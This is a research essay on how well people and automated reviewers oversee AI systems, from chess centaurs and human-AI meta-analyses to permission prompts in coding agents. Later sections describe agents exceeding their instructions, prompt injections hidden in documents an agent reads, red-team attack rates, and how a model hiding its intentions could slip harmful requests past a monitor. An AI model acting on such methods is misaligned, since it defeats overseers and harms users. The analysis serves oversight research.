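Simulations can avoid the ceiling by using opponents weak enough to beat. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) uses Maia, a program trained to imitate strong amateurs, as the human partner and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, as the machine partner. Whenever the two disagree, a third program, the "manager", chooses between their moves.

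When the partners were about equally strong, the team did much better than either alone. Against a fixed opponent, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela scored 35% alone. The team scored up to 50% with a strong chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager trained to recognize which partner was better in which positions.

The researchers then made Leela stronger while keeping Maia the same. Both managers still improved on Leela alone when the gap in strength was modest, but neither did when it was larger. Even then, an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game after each suggested move got considerably better results than Leela alone by occasionally choosing Maia's move.

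So a much weaker partner can still make valuable suggestions, and the hard part is recognising them. The oracle's success overstates what a real overseer could achieve, because the oracle had exact information about how the opponent would respond. Leela also played without searching ahead, which makes it far weaker than the engines that correspondence players use. With a top engine, a weaker partner's useful suggestions could be much rarer.

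### What carries over from chess

Chess is good evidence that a person can be worse than a machine and still be useful as its overseer. Centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, were still competitive with engines alone in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. But chess also shows that a person's contribution can shrink without the person getting any worse, as engines improve and their error rate falls towards the overseer's break-even rate.

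The time available matters too. By the players' own accounts, people stopped being useful first in very fast games and last in correspondence chess. An overseer with a few seconds per decision may therefore stop adding anything long before one who can spend a day investigating, so results from careful expert review may not apply to people who approve actions quickly.

Other features of chess make it a poor guide to how soon people will stop being useful elsewhere. Players and engines can both see the whole board, so the person rarely knows anything relevant that the engine doesn't, except about the opponent. In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-welfare workers had heard a phone call that their tool hadn't used, and improving the formula alone wouldn't have given the tool what the caller said.

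The rules of chess also define success completely, so users don't need to tell an engine what they want. But someone supervising an AI agent may know a task's purpose when nobody has explained it to the agent. If the agent skilfully does the wrong job, that person can correct it even if they couldn't have done the work as well themselves.

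## Why do people paired with machines often do worse than the better of the two?

Several of the machines described so far did better alone than with a person correcting them. Vaccaro and colleagues tested how general this pattern is by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

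The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common measure called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (their typical spread), with a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 of these values, called effect sizes.

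| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
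| … in creation tasks (open-ended answers) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The figure of −0.54 matters most for oversight. It measures how the pair did compared with the AI alone when the AI was the better partner, so the people in those experiments made the AI's results worse.

One reason is that a better machine leaves fewer errors for people to correct, but this can't be the whole explanation. The AI was equally accurate on the fake hotel reviews and the bird photographs described at the start, so people had equal room to improve on it, yet they made its results worse on the reviews and better on the birds. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That fits the results, although the meta-analysis didn't test it directly.

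### How far the average applies to oversight

These experiments were mostly about taking advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 370 effect sizes and found only two in which the system carried out its own solution unless a person vetoed it. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and nobody had to supervise the system while doing another job.

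The results also varied widely, and almost none of the variation came from chance differences in who took part. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, which could hide the value of an overseer who makes many small mistakes but prevents a rare disaster.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs. If two partners are about equally good, the one that scored higher in the experiment was probably a bit lucky, so its score is too high a standard for the pair.

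The age of the AI systems seems to matter less than we might expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

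Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update came with a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers can use the other 91% to test whether an AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

### Would feedback fix it?

Berger and colleagues, who first posted their re-analysis in December 2025, think the original result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave this feedback.

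Pairs that got feedback did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and pairs without it did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This makes sense if people need to see results before they can tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good.

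The evidence is still thin. Only 24 effect sizes involved both feedback and explanations, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets that let them follow people from case to case. When useful signals were available, participants learned to agree with an AI that outperformed them. This brings the pair closer to the AI's level, but an overseer who learns only to stop interfering does not make the pair better than the AI alone.

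In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked about 3,500 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Everyone saw an AI's probability estimate for at least some of the statements. Participants earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after every statement. Those who saw the AI's estimate for every statement were right about 73% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

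Real overseers often get much less feedback than this. A judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and a doctor may not hear about a missed cancer for years.

### A theorem about combining two opinions

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for settling disagreements between a person and a machine, such as following whichever is more confident, is safe in every situation. This is true even if both judge their own confidence perfectly.

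Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the probability that a borrower will repay a loan. Both are calibrated, which means, for example, that of all the borrowers either one gives a 70% chance, exactly 70% repay. Working alone, each predicts repayment when the estimate is above 50%. The example below applies the proof's method to 24 loans.

| Loans | Does the borrower repay? | Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Prediction of the more confident partner |
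|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 70% | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | 100% | 70% | Yes |
| 3 | No | 70% | 40% | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | 70% | 100% | Yes |

The person and the machine each get 19 loans right alone, but following whichever is more confident gets only 18 right. Estimates of 70% are right 70% of the time overall, but they are always wrong when the other partner's estimate is 40%. This pattern can't be detected from either partner's estimates alone.

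According to the theorem, any fixed rule for combining the two estimates does worse than the less accurate partner in some situation like this one, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner. This applies to averaging the estimates and to following the more confident partner.

The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions scored by the share that are right. It doesn't establish how often the bad situations occur, so a rule could fail in theory and still work well in most hospitals or banks. It also assumes that nobody has records of how the two partners' estimates relate to the outcomes. Feedback could help by providing such records. Someone who had them for these loans would notice that borrowers never repay when the estimates are 40% and 70%, and could get all 24 right.

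Peng and colleagues identify one form of collaboration that is always safe, which is to follow one partner unless the other is certain. If the person overrules the machine only when their own estimate is 0% or 100%, the pair gets 21 of the 24 loans right. In practice, such an overseer corrects only obvious errors.

The guarantee holds only if the overseer is never wrong when certain, and even 95% confidence isn't enough. Most people don't meet this standard. In the fact-checking experiment, 16% of the statements participants called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true. An organisation that tells its overseers to step in only when they are certain should check how often they are right when they feel certain.

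### Where the losses come from

Psychologists have found several reasons why overseers miss a machine's errors or spoil its correct outputs.

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 32%. People who could consult it answered only 11% correctly and declined 2%. In a similar experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence ratings from 30 to 76.

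When people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, the incentive raised accuracy with the AI to 16%, but people without it reached 27% for the same pay. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the experiment shows how people respond to bad advice, but not whether a more reliable AI would hurt them overall. Doctors also did worse in the trial described earlier, in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions.

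Attention can also fade when a machine seems dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people operate a flight simulator while an automated system watched for faults and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at noticing the missed faults if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they did well either way. An overseer with other work may therefore miss errors that the same person would catch in a test where monitoring is the only task, even apart from the effect of rare targets.

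People in the fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when the AI's rating was more confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. This is partly sensible, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it did little damage to participants' own judgement.

Relying on a machine may gradually make people worse at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI's introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so changes in patients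 or workload could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to notice what the AI misses.

People may also fail to catch errors because they share the machine's blind spots. If someone is right in 80% of cases and the machine goes wrong only in the other 20%, they will catch none of its errors, not 80% of them.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this problem in data from an earlier experiment, in which people chatting with a language model had outscored both the model and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

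In a new experiment, people used online research to check a model's long answers. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

The opposite problem is distrust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let people stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. An overseer who reacts this way will override many correct outputs after one memorable failure.

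Bad overrides can also come from overconfidence rather than distrust. In the fact-checking experiment, participants gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1 points. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study weighted their own evidence about correctly but gave the AI's too little weight. Telling overseers to trust the AI more might therefore help some professionals and do little for amateurs.

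### Do the usual remedies work?

Any remedy that makes people more sceptical of a machine is likely to make them catch more of its errors but also overrule it more often when it is right, so we need to measure both.

Explanations have been the most popular remedy, but the results have been disappointing. In the original meta-analysis, they did not significantly change how pairs performed relative to the better partner. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with bigger improvements over people alone, but that doesn't show that pairs did better than the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) warns that detailed explanations can make people rely on a system too much, while less detailed ones can prompt them to question it.

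Showing people the case against an answer may work better than explaining the answer. Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a model's arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Either the arguments also made people doubt correct answers, or the overall gain was too small to detect because the model was right 75% of the time.

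Another option is to make people decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways to make people stop and think, such as delaying the AI's answer. Participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the AI's answer with an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

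Deciding first also means doing the whole task by hand, which removes much of the reason for having a machine. And it might not help people who overrate their own judgement, since they would start with an answer they are reluctant to give up.

The best-tested alternative is to let the machine decide when its confidence is high and send people only the uncertain cases. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI decided alone when its probability estimate was below about a third or above about two-thirds.

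| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when sure, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when sure, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People improved on the AI here, but only by 1.6 points, and only when they were kept away from the cases where it was confident. Almost all of the gain came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the AI's estimate. People could also search the web, while the AI, GPT-4o, could not. They might not have that advantage today.

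In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right 86.4% of the time. They predict that people would still do better than the model on about 14% of the statements, but by such small margins that the best division of work between them would barely improve on the model alone. Even this may overstate what people add, because some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the official answers. When the researchers rechecked 50 of those answers, they disagreed with three and couldn't settle another three.

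Sending people only the cases the machine is uncertain about also leaves its confident errors unchecked. That is acceptable if all errors are equally serious, as they were in this experiment, but it would be dangerous if a confident error could be catastrophic.

The 2026 meta-analysis gives some support to dividing the work in other ways, such as giving people and the AI different parts of a task. Pairs that did this performed better, relative to their stronger partner, than pairs that didn't. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these comparisons as exploratory.

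### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

If people often can't correct a machine, rules that require them to do so could do more harm than good. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. Many of these policies let governments use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person supervises them or has the final say. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

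Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then submit this evidence for public review.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people can't oversee algorithms. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that a software fault had made too low, and most laboratory studies test how people use an algorithm's advice, not how well they veto its decisions. But Green's argument doesn't depend on oversight failing everywhere. If it works in some places and fails in others, a law that merely requires a person to be present doesn't distinguish the places where it works from those where it fails.

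The best reply is that people can serve purposes other than accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person can justify a decision, take responsibility for it, treat those affected with dignity, or slow a process down. A meta-analysis of accuracy wouldn't measure any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that people may be worth including in high-stakes work if they reduce rare, very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

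Defenders can add that oversight rules can be combined with other safeguards. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems' accuracy, data quality and risk management. Dropping the oversight requirement wouldn't remove a flawed tool from use, and might leave nobody with the power to stop it.

This reply justifies keeping people involved, but it doesn't show that they make decisions safer. Making people responsible may not make them more careful, since Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on the algorithm. The other purposes of oversight need evidence too. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch errors could be required to measure how many they catch, and one that relies on them to justify decisions could be required to show that families receive an explanation they can challenge.

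## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can delete files, install software and change live databases. By default, it used to ask its user for permission before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automated reviewer on several paid plans, partly because of an experiment in which people approved more than six out of seven dangerous commands.

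### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Once per tester, partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

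Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode, the automated reviewer, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
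| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode raises the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points, or one more dangerous command in every 175, while adding auto mode to a person raises it by 76 points. The person's marginal contribution, meaning what they add to the other safeguards, is much smaller than their catch rate of 13.6%.

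The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Given their catch rate, they would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so they seem to have had trouble with many of the same commands. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one difficult command could explain most of the overlap.

The 0.6-point figure also holds only if people would behave the same way with auto mode running. They might check commands less carefully because they trusted it, or more carefully because they saw fewer prompts. The figure counts every command equally, so it would understate the importance of the testers' six catches if those included the most destructive commands.

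Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after answering many prompts. But people who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the drop may come from differences between testers.

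### How far does the result apply?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people might read a command more carefully if it could delete a month of their own work. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

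The swapped commands may have been unusually easy for software to recognise. They may have had little to do with the task, while a real agent's dangerous command often looks like a sensible next step.

The biggest gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so we know their catch rate but not their break rate. In everyday use, Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, they would do more harm than good unless at least about 18% of the agent's commands were dangerous (their break-even error rate). In an earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which with an 89% catch rate gives a break-even error rate of about 0.4%.

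These estimates combine figures from different settings and count a needless block as being as bad as a dangerous command. If needless blocks matter less, as they usually do, human overseers could be worth having at error rates much lower than 18%. Auto mode would still have the advantage, because it was better on both measures.

### Approval fatigue at work

Anthropic's data on real use point in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate can't show this by itself. If 97% of commands are harmless, someone who checks every one perfectly will also approve 97%.

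Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This shows that people push back when the agent asks about something that matters to them. But a programmer can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so we shouldn't expect users to reject permission prompts at a similar rate.

There is clearer evidence that many people try to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on time, fatigue, trust and how risky the task feels.

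*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Like crash reports, these reports leave out the interventions that worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often human review fails.

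Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, which runs without it, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison could mislead because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 160 sessions in total in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions involving serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. People may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work. A fair comparison would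 require counting harmful sessions as a share of all sessions and, ideally, assigning the mode at random.

### Do clearer prompts help?

People do much better in experiments where the prompts are easier to understand and bad requests are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day of emails and travel. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

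Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. That gives a break rate of 5.9% and a break-even error rate of about 9%. The catch rate may understate their judgement, because one of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of them allowed and many real users might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

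For another group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and referred the other ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. Any unrequested action that went ahead had therefore been approved by a person. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

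A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel already protected. Yan recruited some of this group separately instead of assigning everyone at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

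A plain description of an agent's next action isn't always enough to judge it by. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

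The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| What the volunteer saw | Catch rate | Break rate | Break-even error rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 15.6% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 23 seconds |
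| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 33 seconds |

With more information, volunteers blocked more unsafe requests but also more harmless ones, in almost the same proportion, so the break-even error rate hardly moved. Fuller displays make the reviewer more useful if an agent's requests are unsafe more often than that rate, but make things worse if they are unsafe less often, at least when allowing an unsafe action is as harmful as refusing a harmless one. If an unsafe action is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the break-even rate falls to about 1.8% for both the simplest and the fullest display.

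The counts are small, and the differences in break rate could easily be due to chance, as could the summary's advantage over the plain log. The summary also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with each display.

The catch rates in these two experiments are roughly three to six times as high as in Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean the volunteers were better overseers than the professional testers. Between 39% and 70% of the requests the volunteers saw were bad, depending on the group, and judging requests was their only task. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and saw one planted command, possibly after dozens of harmless ones. We should expect people to miss more when there is rarely anything to find, as airport screeners and radiologists do.

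### How good are the automated reviewers?

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to compare each risky action with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsiders them. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision back to a person.

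An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted something harmful beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. The fast check alone missed 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut needless blocks to 0.4% but increased misses. This is worthwhile when dangerous actions are rare, because it lowers the break-even error rate from about 8% to 0.5%.

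In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The user is well placed to catch this mistake because they know what they meant. Employees had already caught at least some of the 52 cases by refusing the action.

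Anthropic therefore warned that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment with 1,053 testers is compatible with this advice, but it suggests that an ordinary permission prompt won't make people review changes that carefully.

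OpenAI has a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and needs a separate agent's approval to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and Auto-review refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

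| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked in real use | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of actions sent for review |
| Catch rate for agents exceeding their instructions | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Catch rate for attacks | 94.3% of synthetic attempts to leak data | 99.3% of synthetic attacks using hidden instructions |

A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests it received, more than the 97% that Anthropic's users approve, and still caught most of the dangerous actions in OpenAI's tests. The companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which system is better. OpenAI also didn't ask people to review the same cases, so its results can't show whether Auto-review does better than a person.

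Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made a more direct comparison. It hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and made 720 attempts to get each agent to do something harmful. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference came from the underlying models. Without any reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

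Automated reviewers also have weaknesses. Testers working with OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it wouldn't reliably stop a model that was hiding its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

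### Checking the finished work

People who stop approving individual commands can still review what the agent produces. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Because agents' code was hard to review, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

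*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how that shortcut can fail. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a "silent" defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

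Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have separated good code from bad.

The failures usually happened because participants checked the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the automatic tests. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example provided would never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants ran a check that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what the result meant.

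Feedback may have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant in the second half, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice or from suspecting a trap.

Seeing the agent fail had a shorter effect, if any. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

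The results also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a program that merged overlapping class times. A different set of defects could have produced a very different average. The study doesn't report how often participants damaged code that was already correct, so we can't calculate their net contribution from it either.

A better display of the agent's steps doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that looks things up and completes tasks on the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed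 it. Only three of those users noticed.

The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people using a flowchart of its steps noticed 39% of the time, compared with 65% for those using a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people who missed an error said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. People used each display on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

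For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with it, and their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. But the published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one.

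### What people add besides blocking

Supervising an agent also involves telling it things it doesn't know and changing its direction, which tests based on dangerous commands don't measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work that the agent does between one stop and the next.)

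Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. But people who no longer approve each action can only stop one by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that they are watching more closely. The data also don't show how often an interruption improved the result.

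*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasons for stepping in among 20 people who completed 400 web tasks with an agent. Participants corrected mistakes and took over on web pages that the agent couldn't handle. They also added preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, that they hadn't thought to mention until they saw the agent choosing something else. Checking the agent's work against the original instructions could not have caught this last kind of problem.

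The strongest figures in favour of human help come from *Atria Dawn* (2026), in which a team used agents to develop an AI model. Team members recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. They said that human help got the work moving again in 76% of cases and that the agent recovered by itself in 23%.

| Type of human help | Share of all difficulties |
|---|---|
| Adding context or clarifying requirements | 35.2% |
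| Diagnosing the problem or changing the method | 34.7% |
| Editing part of the work | 3.2% |
| Taking over the task | 0.7% |

People mostly helped by giving the agent information or a new approach, and rarely by doing the work themselves. This resembles the child-welfare hotline, where workers could correct a faulty score because they knew something the tool didn't account for. But these are people's recollections of how they helped, and nobody tested whether the agent would have recovered without them. An agent that needs clearer requirements also isn't necessarily doing anything dangerous, so the 76% measures help with finishing the work more than safety.

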